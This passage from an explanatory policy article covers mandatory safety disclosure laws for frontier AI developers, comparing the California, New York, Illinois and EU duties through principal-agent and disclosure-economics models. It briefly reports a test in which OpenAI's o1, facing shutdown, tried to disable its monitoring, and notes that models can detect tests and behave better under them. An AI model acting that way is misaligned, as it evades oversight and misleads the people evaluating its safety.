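# Mandatory Disclosure by AI Developers to Outside Overseers

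## AI developers, their overseers and the gap between them

Mandatory disclosure by AI developers is a legal duty on the companies that build the most capable AI models to give specified information to a government body or to the public. Some of that information concerns what the models can do and how they behaved in tests. The rest concerns the company's own conduct, such as which risks it looked for, why it released a model when it did, and what went wrong afterwards. California was the first US state to enact such a duty, which took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed their own. Legislators chose disclosure because the companies know far more about their models than the people who oversee them do. It is less clear that requiring companies to disclose more will make them behave better.

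Policy writers call companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frontier developers. US state law identifies them by computing power. In California, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. (A foundation model learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.) A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

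Computing power is a stand-in for danger, which is harder to write into a statute. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. It uses "could" because many precautions have to come before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. The paper concedes that this definition is too imprecise for regulators to use and suggests a computing threshold as a starting point.

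A developer learns what its model can do through evaluations, which test the model's abilities and behaviour. They include red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out dangerous abilities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called current techniques "nascent and ad hoc" and noted that models can often detect when someone is testing them. When they do, a test may understate the harm a model would do once released. Evaluation results therefore need interpreting, and the developer holds both the results and most of the information an outsider would need to interpret them.

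An overseer is a body outside the company whose role is to watch or constrain it. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, and the state's Attorney General can sue. Auditors and independent evaluators are overseers too, although many evaluators get access only if the developer agrees. Journalists and academics have no such role, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that they and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice when a technology does harm.

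CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes governments as weighing the protection of citizens against innovation and competition with other countries. Companies bear the costs of regulation but also need public trust. No developer wants a catastrophe, but a developer collects most of the profit from an early release and would bear only part of the damage if the release went badly, so it has reason to accept more risk than its overseer would. Anthropic, itself a developer, made a similar point in Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, warning that without transparency requirements developers may face incentives to put growth ahead of safety.

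### Developer misalignment and model misalignment

Developer misalignment is the gap between what an AI developer does and what its overseer wants it to do. It differs from model misalignment, the more common subject of AI safety research, in which an AI model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) illustrates the difference with two examples. Ted builds a program to screen job applicants and removes race from the training data to avoid racial bias. The program still infers race from names, addresses and schools, and makes biased decisions. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network. He learns that it is sharply increasing political polarization but changes nothing. Ted has a problem of *direct alignment* because his system does not do what its operator wants. Mark's system does what he wants, but he has a problem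 of *social alignment*, which also takes into account the welfare of everyone the system affects. Better engineering might solve Ted's problem but not Mark's, and Korinek and Balwit conclude that social alignment generally needs outside intervention through laws, norms or markets.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four parties (the AI system, its user, its developer and society) and lists the ways a technology can favour one at another's expense. One is technology that benefits the developer while harming society, for example by "creating undue risk". Gabriel and colleagues add that developers may find it profitable to move quickly instead of running adequate analysis. They apply the word "misaligned" to the technology. Developer misalignment locates the fault in the company's choices, so it also covers choices that leave no trace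 in the product, like skipping a test or keeping quiet about an incident.

The definition measures a developer against its overseer's wishes, but an overseer can want the wrong thing. Gabriel and colleagues themselves list technology that unduly limits users' freedom for a collective goal as another kind of failure. Closing the gap is an improvement only if the overseer's goals are sound, and some opponents of disclosure laws doubt that they are.

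The two kinds of misalignment can occur separately. A conscientious company can release a misaligned model because nobody knew how to detect the fault, and Mark's obedient software is an example of the reverse. But they are linked, because a developer that cuts its testing is more likely to release a misaligned model without knowing it. Bommasani and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o1 model, led to believe that it would be shut down and that someone was monitoring it, tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time. If each run of such a test is independent, a team that makes ten runs has about a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), while a team that makes a hundred has less than a 1% chance. The extra runs take time, and a company racing a competitor may skip them.

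### The principal-agent problem

Economists call situations like this principal-agent problems. A *principal* hands a task to an *agent* who knows more and wants different things, which makes it hard to get the agent to serve the principal's goals. Korinek and Balwit stress that this difficulty persists. The principal delegates because the agent knows more, but the freedom the agent needs to use that knowledge also lets an agent with other goals do damage.

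A mechanic tells a car owner that the brake pads have worn out, and the owner cannot tell whether that is true. This is a problem of *hidden information*, in which the agent (the mechanic) knows something the principal (the owner) does not. If the owner pays for new pads, they also cannot tell whether the mechanic fitted them. This is a problem of *hidden action*, in which the agent does something the principal cannot see. Handing back the old pads is a form of disclosure, and it helps more with hidden information than with hidden action.

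Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and test results suggest it could help a novice produce a pathogen. The company could spend another month testing and strengthening its safeguards, or it could release the model before a rival releases one. The test results are hidden information. Whether the company did the extra month's work, and whether it followed its own safety plan, are hidden actions. The company can disclose the results by publishing a table, but to learn about the hidden actions an overseer needs records of what the company decided and did, and some way of checking those records.

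The principal-agent model fits imperfectly because the overseer did not hire the developer. A textbook principal can offer the agent a bonus, whereas an overseer has mainly penalties, and customers and investors pay the developer. Still, overseers do delegate to developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the think tank the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California as relying on the companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it.

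Before any state had a disclosure law, AI developers told the public little about their models. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they made public. The average score was 47% for information on risks, 31% for what developers were doing to reduce them, and 15% for the effects of their models once in use.

Most of what developers did publish was voluntary. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), which argues for legislation, points out that companies can withdraw voluntary disclosure as their models become more powerful, and that a legal duty would prevent this. Both voluntary and required disclosures can be public or confidential. Publication lets anyone spot an error or a broken promise. Confidential reports to an agency can include details that would help an attacker or a competitor,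 but fewer people can check them. Bommasani and colleagues favour publication in many cases but accept that some information should go only to a government agency or a trusted auditor. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the state's bill, legislators removed risk assessments of models that developers use internally from the public requirements during drafting, and had summaries sent confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services.

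### From voluntary commitments to statute

In 2023 the Biden administration secured voluntary commitments from leading developers, including public reports on their models, and companies made further pledges at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. A 2023 executive order required leading companies to share safety test results with the federal government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make this a standing rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) listed development activities, cybersecurity measures and red-teaming results among the things companies would report, and justified the rule on grounds of national defence. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes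 Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the reports would have been quarterly and would have covered plans for the following six months. The threshold for models was 10^26 operations, the same as California later adopted. The rule never took effect. President Trump rescinded the executive order on 20 January 2025, which halted both the rulemaking and the duty to submit test results. In IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House science official, said the industry had long argued that companies could adopt good practice voluntarily, and that the country was now in a "live experiment" to find out.

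The states acted without waiting for the result. California's legislature had already passed a broader safety bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. The central idea of their report, by Bommasani and colleagues, was "trust but verify". Developers know their technology best, so policy should draw on their expertise and have them publish what they know. Outsiders must then be able to check it, through independent evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and a system for reporting harms after release. The group drew this lesson partly from tobacco and oil companies, whose internal research on the harm their products did stayed largely out of public view, but it did not attribute the same motives to AI companies. Newsom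 signed the resulting law, SB 53, in September 2025. Anthropic supported it and the trade group Chamber of Progress opposed it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, complained in a California State Senate press release that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. That December Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, as Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) report in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Congress has not yet passed its own law. The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require disclosure, incident reporting and outside review nationally. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, one of its two authors is now rewriting it so that it would displace only weaker state laws.

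### Three positions on disclosure

Those who see disclosure as the right first step argue that governments may entrench rules that do not work if they regulate early, but may leave society exposed if they wait. Disclosure duties produce evidence in the meantime. Ziosi and her co-authors call SB 53 "a critical first step" that should not be the last, and expect what it reveals to inform later policies. (Their report and the California one share a lead writer, Scott Singer, so this is not an independent endorsement.) Anthropic made a similar case in July 2025, arguing that evaluation methods go out of date within months, which would make rigid standards counterproductive, and that disclosure could help policymakers judge whether further regulation was warranted. The argument depends on somebody acting on the evidence while there is still time.

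By June 2026 Anthropic had concluded that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* cited the thousands of serious software vulnerabilities that one of the company's models had found that year. The accompanying framework, Anthropic (2026), proposes that an independent evaluator see each developer's unredacted risk reports, examine its most capable models and publish a review. A government agency would then have some means of stopping dangerous releases. The draft bill that followed is more cautious. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge to halt a model, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also override some state laws, so a company operating in every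 state has a reason to support it.

The view that disclosure needs verification and enforcement was not new. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues called for reporting duties alongside safety standards and an authority able to penalize companies that ignored them, possibly through licences. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify that companies comply, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) compares the law with nuclear regulation, which has inspections and verification protocols, and argues that the law is not enough. I don't think this camp is very far from the first.

 

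Bommasani and colleagues also wrote that transparency is "often insufficient" without verification. The current disagreement is over whether a state should gather evidence before it takes the power to stop a release, or take that power first.

Opponents argue that the burdens of disclosure duties outweigh their benefits. In a letter opposing SB 1047, the National Venture Capital Association predicted burdens on developers "without proportional safety benefits", with small startups suffering most (NVCA, 2024). That bill went well beyond disclosure, and the point about startups applies less to SB 53, which reserves its heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) objects to state legislation more broadly. a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* argues that some state proposals would impose significant costs on developers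 in other states, often with unclear benefits for the state itself. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, defends what he calls "permissionless innovation". R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarizes his view that experiments should proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should address specific abuses.

Thierer's condition is harder to invoke than it was, because Ziosi and her co-authors report that models have since exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. But the existence of a real threat does not show that disclosure reduces it, and opponents have a better argument on this point. A Chamber of Progress analyst quoted by Semafor objected that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". A company could file every document on time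 and still release a model it should have held back. Advocates of verification accept this too, but they want to add inspectors, while the Chamber of Progress would drop the paperwork.

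## How a duty to disclose can change a developer's conduct

A legal duty to file a document can make an AI developer more careful only if the filing has consequences or the company expects it to. Disclosure could affect conduct in at least five ways. Some work only if the overseer is competent and has legal powers, while others hardly need an overseer.

### Five routes

The most direct way a duty to disclose can change a developer's conduct is by making lapses easier to detect. An overseer who receives a log of the tests a company ran is more likely to notice that a test is missing than one who relies on press reports. The company knows this, so the risk of being caught can deter it from skipping tests even if nobody brings a case.

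Companies may also take more care because they expect outsiders to judge them even when they have broken no rule. If specialists will read how a team tested for biological risk, the team has a reason to run a hundred trials instead of ten. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, argue that less cautious developers would invest more in safety if outside experts could verify their claims. They add that a duty to report evaluation results could deter companies from speeding up development at the expense of safety. They argue by analogy with aviation, healthcare and finance, and did not measure any of these effects.

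Publishing a disclosure can let customers, investors and courts put pressure on the developer. A bank choosing between two models may prefer the one with the better security record. Investors may pay less for a company with repeated incidents, and a victim who sues can use the company's own report to show what it knew. A confidential filing to an agency creates little of this pressure. The pressure is strongest for harms that fall on the readers themselves. A bank cares whether a model leaks its data, but it has little commercial reason to care whether the same model could help a stranger make a pathogen. Customers are therefore likely to press developers more about ordinary faults than about the large-scale risks that led legislators to act.

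Fourth, a duty to disclose can change how the company's own managers act. To complete a report, someone has to ask whether a test took place, and someone senior has to sign the answer. A manager who would never have decided to drop a safeguard, but would have neglected it before a deadline, may notice in time to fix it. Other developers can learn from the report too. Kolt and colleagues expect accounts of failures to help companies revise their safety plans, emergency procedures and customer screening, and they propose that only developers who contribute such information should receive it. The internal check can work without a penalty if the company means well, but it can become routine, and after a few years the legal department may be copying most of each report from the previous one.

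Disclosure can also lead to better rules. Kolt and colleagues note that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not address foundation models, and attribute this to the gap between what industry and governments know. This is the slowest way for disclosure to change conduct, but the resulting rules would bind every developer, including those that had disclosed little. However, a company that expects its evidence to lead to stricter rules for itself has a reason to produce less of it.

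### The compliance condition

Some simple arithmetic shows when detection is enough. Suppose a developer saves an amount S by skipping a safeguard. S includes staff time, computing costs and the extra profit from an earlier release, minus whatever the company expects to lose directly if the omission causes harm. Let q be the chance that the overseer learns of the omission, and L the loss that then follows. L can include a fine, damages, lost contracts or an order to withdraw the model. A developer that cares only about money will keep the safeguard if

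q × L ≥ S

Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million (S) and the developer would lose $50 million (L) if the overseer found out it had skipped the safeguard. If the overseer has a 10% chance of finding out (q), the expected loss is $5 million and the developer skips the safeguard. If a disclosure law raises q to 60%, the expected loss is $30 million and the developer keeps it. The decision changes at 40%, where the expected loss equals the cost of the safeguard. A weaker law that raised q from 10% to 30% would not change this decision, but it would protect cheaper safeguards, because the developer would keep any that cost up to $15 million, rather than $5 million.

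Now suppose L is only $1 million.

| Chance the overseer learns (q) | Expected loss if L is $50 million | Expected loss if L is $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $5 million | $0.1 million |
| 0.4 | $20 million | $0.4 million |
| 0.6 | $30 million | $0.6 million |
| 1.0 | $50 million | $1 million |

Even if the overseer learns of every omission, the developer gains $19 million by skipping the safeguard. No amount of disclosure closes that gap, and only a larger L can. (L covers more than the fine, so a small fine does not always mean a small L.)

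A large enough penalty can make up for a low chance of detection. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) notes in a footnote that an arbitrarily small chance of checking is enough if the check reveals exactly what the agent did and high penalties are possible. In the example, L would have to be $2 billion if q were 0.01. Many developers could not pay that, and few checks reveal exactly what a developer did.

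Inexact checks can also lead the overseer to blame a developer that kept the safeguard. If this happens with probability e, keeping the safeguard carries an expected loss too, so skipping it adds only (q − e) × L. With q at 0.6, e at 0.3 and L at $50 million, skipping adds $15 million of expected loss, which is too little to stop the developer from skipping. Disclosure therefore improves compliance only if it helps the overseer tell developers that kept the safeguard from those that skipped it.

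### When extra information has value

Holmström formalizes this idea in the main result of the same paper. He considers a principal who pays an agent but cannot see the agent's effort, only an outcome that depends partly on effort and partly on luck. Pay that depends on the outcome gives the agent a reason to work, but it also makes the agent bear the luck, which a cautious agent dislikes. Holmström proves that a second signal the principal can observe has value, meaning that a contract using it can make both sides better off, if and only if it is informative about the agent's action.

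"Informative" has a precise meaning here. Write x for the outcome, y for the signal and a for the action, and let f(x, y; a) be the probability density of seeing x and y together when the agent does a. The signal is uninformative if

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

The action a appears only in the second factor, which does not contain y, so someone who already knows x learns nothing more about a from y. In every other case the signal has some value, however noisy it is.

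In Holmström's example, a repairman services a machine that may break because of a part he looks after or one he does not. A principal who sees only when the machine broke down has to hold him responsible for some bad luck. If the principal can find out which part failed, it can pay him more when the failure was outside his control and get the same effort from him at lower cost.

An overseer can learn very little about how careful an AI developer is from the outcome alone. Suppose a careful developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a careless one has a 3 in 1,000 chance. If an overseer starts out thinking a developer is equally likely to be either, a year without a catastrophe should raise the estimated chance that it is careful from 50% to only 50.05%. Suppose instead that the overseer sees a complete set of test records, which 90% of careful developers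 can produce and 30% of careless ones can. The estimate then rises to 75%. These figures are invented, but whenever catastrophes are rare, such records are more informative than a year without one. This is the best theoretical argument for making developers disclose what they did instead of waiting to see what happens.

Holmström also shows that the principal can save money by monitoring only some of the time. A signal is still informative if the principal collects it only after a bad outcome or at random. Incident reports resemble the first arrangement and spot inspections the second.

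Holmström's theorem has limits that matter for disclosure laws. It shows that a signal has some value but, as he points out, not how much, so collecting the signal could still cost more than it is worth. The principal must also be able to make pay depend on the signal. Holmström notes that if administrative reasons limit the parties to a certain class of contracts, an informative signal may bring no improvement within that class. An overseer who can only impose a small fixed fine is in roughly that position.

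The theorem also assumes an agent who dislikes risk. In the standard theory, a principal could make a risk-neutral agent bear all the gains and losses, and would then not need to monitor it. This would not work for catastrophic risks, because no developer could pay for the worst outcomes. The developer would go bankrupt, and the public would bear the remaining losses.

Later work has qualified the result without overturning it. Holmström's proof uses the first-order approach, which considers only whether the agent would gain by changing its effort slightly. A developer may instead drop a safeguard altogether. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) takes such large changes into account and gives a new condition for a signal to have value. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016), describes his shift from models focused on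 pay for performance to broader ones in which employees have several tasks, and close monitoring of one task can draw effort away from the others. A developer that must publish its cybersecurity tests but not its research on model misalignment may move staff from the research to the tests.

### When seeing decisions makes them worse

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) models an expert agent who wants a principal to think well of the agent's ability. In this model, observing the consequences of the agent's action helps the principal, but observing the action itself can do harm.

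In Prat's example, two options, A and B, are equally likely to be the right one. Half of all experts are able. An able expert always recognises when A is right but can only guess when B is right. A less able expert guesses in both cases. Neither the expert nor the principal knows whether the expert is able.

Suppose first that the principal sees only whether the choice succeeded. If experts follow their own evidence, the principal puts the chance that an expert is able at 3/5 after a success and 2/5 after a failure. Experts therefore want to succeed, and following their evidence gives them the best chance. They make the right choice 5/8 of the time.

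Now suppose the principal also sees which option the expert chose, and still assumes that experts follow their evidence. If A turns out to be right, the principal estimates a 2/3 probability that an expert who chose A is able. The principal concludes that an expert who chose B is not able, because an able expert would not have missed that A was right. If B turns out to be right, either choice leaves the estimate at 1/2. Choosing A never makes an expert look worse than choosing B, and sometimes makes them look much better, so even an expert whose evidence points to B will choose A. The choice is then right only half the time, and the principal no longer learns anything about ability.

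This is consistent with Holmström's result, which assumes that the principal can set pay in advance according to what it observes. In Prat's model the principal cannot do this, so the expert cares only about reputation. Even then, observing actions does harm only when one of the two pieces of private evidence the expert might receive is a much stronger sign of ability than the other. Otherwise the expert makes the same decisions as when actions are hidden, and the principal learns more about which experts are able.

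AI developers who must disclose their safety work may do what is expected of a competent developer, even when their own evidence suggests a different course. For example, safety staff may suspect a danger that no other company tests for. If an overseer will read the test plan, the company may spend its testing time on familiar tests because they look more professional than unusual ones. This risk applies mainly to matters of judgement, such as which tests to choose, and much less to matters of diligence, such as whether the company ran a test it had promised to run.

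Prat finds that observing actions and observing consequences work better together. The more likely the principal is to see the consequences, the more safely it can observe the action, because fear of failure discourages conformity. This is an argument for disclosure laws that collect incident reports alongside accounts of companies' decisions. It also favours keeping a decision private until its results are visible. Prat cites a finding that all of the more than 30 countries with open-government codes allow some secrecy while a decision is in progress. The advice to wait is hard to follow when the decision is whether to release a dangerous model, because it may be too late to act once the consequences are visible.

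Prat's evidence from real institutions is thin. He points to research finding that American pension funds earned less on their shares than mutual funds did, even though professional investors monitored the pension funds more closely. That fits his model, but the researchers offered close monitoring as only one of several possible explanations.

### Why careful developers might disclose without a law

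A careful developer gains when outsiders know it is careful, so it might publish its evidence without a legal duty. Under certain conditions, everyone with evidence ends up disclosing it, even when it is bad, because readers treat silence as bad news. Economists call this unravelling.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a seller who promises nothing has an empty box.

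The same reasoning applies to safety. Suppose developers' safety quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and outsiders reward each developer according to their best estimate of its quality. If every developer stayed silent, the estimate for each would be 0.5, so those above 0.5 would do better to publish. The remaining silent developers would then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would publish too. This would continue until only the worst developer had nothing to gain by publishing.

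Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result in what he calls a persuasion game, where an interested party, such as a regulated firm, chooses which facts to show a decision-maker, such as its regulator. The regulator's best policy is to assume that any missing information is very unfavourable, and the firm's best response is to reveal everything.

A duty to disclose can add to a law against lying because AI developers have not disclosed everything voluntarily, as their low scores on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index show. If unravelling worked fully, developers would disclose everything because outsiders would assume the worst about anything withheld. A law against lying would then be enough.

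A duty to disclose may change what a developer reports partly because regulators and the public have limited time to read. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only some of the available facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the seller always reports the most favourable ones. Similarly, if a developer has 200 test results and its readers have time for only ten, it could report the ten most favourable without writing anything false. A law can prevent this by specifying which results the developer must report.

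### When disclosure is costly

Unravelling can also stop early because publishing a safety evaluation may help competitors or attackers, or because making it credible may require an expensive audit. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) traces the standard model of this problem to work by Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983.

Suppose disclosure reduces every developer's payoff by 0.1, on the same scale from 0 to 1. A developer at the cut-off, t, is indifferent between publishing, which gives it t − 0.1, and staying silent, which gives it the average quality of the silent group, t/2. Setting the two equal gives t = 0.2. Developers below 0.2 stay silent, and readers know that their quality is low but cannot tell how low it is for any one of them.

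A mandate changes this by fining every developer that stays silent. A fine of F lowers the cut-off from 2 × 0.1 to 2 × (0.1 − F), so a fine of 0.04 lowers it from 0.2 to 0.12, and a fine of 0.1 makes every developer disclose. A fine below the cost of disclosing therefore still makes more developers disclose, although the worst will pay it and stay silent.

### When nobody can tell whether evidence exists

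A developer can also stay silent because it has nothing to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) set out to explain why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their companies' future earnings. In the model that grew out of his work, some managers have no information and cannot prove it, so a manager who withholds bad news can be mistaken for one of them.

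Take safety quality spread evenly between 0 and 1 again, and suppose that each developer has a one-half chance of holding evidence about its own quality. Disclosure is free. Developers with evidence publish if their quality is above some cut-off t. The silent group then contains two kinds of developer:

- Those without evidence make up 1/2 of all developers and have an average quality of 1/2.
- Those with evidence below the cut-off make up t/2 of all developers and have an average quality of t/2.

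The average quality of the whole silent group is therefore

(1/2 × 1/2 + t/2 × t/2) / (1/2 + t/2) = (1 + t²) / (2 + 2t)

A developer exactly at the cut-off gains nothing by publishing, so this average must equal t. That gives t² + 2t − 1 = 0, and t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The developers that know their quality is below 0.41, about a fifth of all developers, stay silent. Another half of all developers are silent because they have no evidence, so outsiders can no longer treat silence as proof of a bad result.

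The cut-off below which developers hide their results falls as more developers hold evidence. It is about 0.24 if 90% of them hold evidence and about 0.09 if 99% do. A rule that requires testing would therefore reduce hiding even if it did not require developers to publish the results. A duty that covers only existing evidence may have the opposite effect by discouraging testing.

I think Dye's model fits AI better than the cost model does. When a company's report gives no result for a particular test, outsiders usually cannot tell whether the company ran it. Requiring the company to state which tests it ran would deal with this directly, even if some results stayed confidential. Buhai (2025), in *Reputation and Disclosure in Dynamic Networks*, analyses a more developed version of the idea. In his model, a sealed record goes onto a public register, and everyone knows who holds it and when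 they review it. If the holder could have released the record at a review and did not, outsiders can rule out the contents that the holder would have released. They could not learn this from the delay if they did not know the record existed.

### Uncertain disclosure costs

Bertomeu and colleagues show that the cost model and Dye's model are two cases of one theory. In that theory, each company knows its own cost of disclosing, but outsiders do not. If the cost is the same for every company, the theory gives the standard cost model. If it is zero for some companies and infinite for the rest, the theory gives Dye's model, because a company without evidence is in the same position as one whose cost of disclosing is infinite.

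A positive cost of disclosure does not always stop unravelling. In the uniform example, the average quality of the silent group gets closer to the cut-off as the cut-off falls, until the gain from standing out is smaller than the cost. When very bad cases are more common, that gap may not shrink. Bertomeu and colleagues give an example in which the average stays one unit below any low cut-off. If disclosure costs less than one unit, the best silent company always gains by publishing, so unravelling goes all the way down. Safety could resemble this example if a few developers are far worse than the rest and outsiders judge silence as harshly as the theory assumes.

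Second, where full disclosure and partial silence are both possible, Bertomeu and colleagues argue that partial silence is the more plausible outcome. Third, when the costs of disclosing are low on average or already very uncertain, making them more uncertain reduces disclosure. A developer's silence then has more possible explanations, so readers have less reason to assume the worst. By this reasoning, voluntary disclosure about AI may be least reliable while nobody knows how courts and competitors will use the disclosed information.

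They also test the theory on 19,060 yearly observations of whether companies issued earnings forecasts. The older models predict that no company will volunteer news worse than a certain threshold, but companies often do. The estimates imply that disclosure costs are positive on average but vary widely. Under the paper's assumptions, about a third of cases would have a negative cost, meaning the company gains from disclosing for some other reason. Some AI developers may likewise publish bad results willingly. Their openness is poor evidence of what other developers are holding back, which is a reason to place the duty on all developers.

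### When disclosure cannot narrow the gap

A developer cannot disclose what it does not know, even under a mandate. If a model behaves well only because it detects that someone is testing it, the company may file an honest report that is wrong. The compliance condition does not help either, because it depends on the company knowing which safeguard it is skipping. A duty to report does not create the better tests that might reveal the danger.

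Disclosure also achieves little if the overseer cannot act on it. According to Kolt and colleagues, a government body needs security for sensitive information, the expertise to understand developers' reports, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to do so impartially. They expect governments to need considerable time and talent to build these capacities. If an agency has no power to respond to a worrying report, L does not change, and the developer will learn this after the first few reports.

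Finally, the loss may be too small to change the developer's decision. In the example with a $1 million loss, the overseer knew everything and the developer still came out $19 million ahead. If the report is public, customers, investors and courts could make the loss large enough, but they have the least reason to do so when the people at risk are strangers to the company. In such cases a disclosure law depends largely on managers who would want to keep the safeguard anyway and need only a reminder.

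## What developers must disclose, and when

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 each require four kinds of document from frontier AI developers. A frontier AI framework explains how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk across all its models. A model report covers a single model and is due at or before its release. A periodic summary covers the risks of models that the company uses internally, and an incident report covers something that has already gone wrong. The European Union's AI Act does not require a separate summary of risks from internal use, but its requirements are otherwise similar, with most of the detail in a Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Companies that decline to sign, such as Meta, must show in some other way that they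 comply with the Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 (framework and audit: 1 January 2028) | 2 August 2025 (enforceable from 2 August 2026) |
| Training compute | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25, with exceptions |
| Framework | Public | Public, in more detail | Public | To the AI Office; public summary only if needed |
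| Model report | Public, at or before release | Public, at or before release | Public, at or before release | To the AI Office before release; public summary only if needed |
| Internal-use summary | Every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, to the Department of Financial Services | Regularly, to the state emergency management agency | None |
| Incident report | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | 72 hours, to the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, to the emergency management agency and Attorney General | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, to the AI Office |
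| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year | Notice to the Commission when a model reaches the threshold |

### Duties already in force

Only the Californian and European duties bind developers in December 2026. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Article 111 gives developers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before August 2025.

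The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, takes effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But METR notes that Illinois delays its framework and audit requirements until 1 January 2028. During 2027, Illinois will therefore expect model reports to summarize the risk assessments a developer made under its framework, without requiring the developer to have a framework. This gap should matter little in practice, because SB 53 already requires the same companies to have a framework.

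All three states place heavier duties on large frontier developers (those with revenue above $500 million). Smaller ones must provide incident reports and a basic model report.

### The framework

The other documents depend on the framework, because a model report describes what the developer did to follow it. The state laws require a framework to address risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come about in one of a few ways, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack on its own or escaping its developer's control. The EU's Code sets no minimum number of deaths. It also covers harmful manipulation, which the state laws leave out, so a framework written only for California could ignore a model's ability to manipulate voters.

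A large developer must explain in its framework how it judges whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to copy it. It must also describe how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version within 30 days. Under SB 53, it must also publish a justification for the change.

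The developer sends the EU version to the AI Office and publishes a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The EU version must explain how the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable and who in the company is responsible for managing it.

None of the state laws sets a standard for the contents. This is the main complaint in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal legislation from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that called SB 53 inadequate as a federal standard. ARI calls the state laws necessary steps but objects that they let companies define safety on their own terms. A developer that sets its danger thresholds very high could comply in full and never have to act on a test result. Publication at least lets outsiders see a company's thresholds and compare them with its competitors'.

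### The model report

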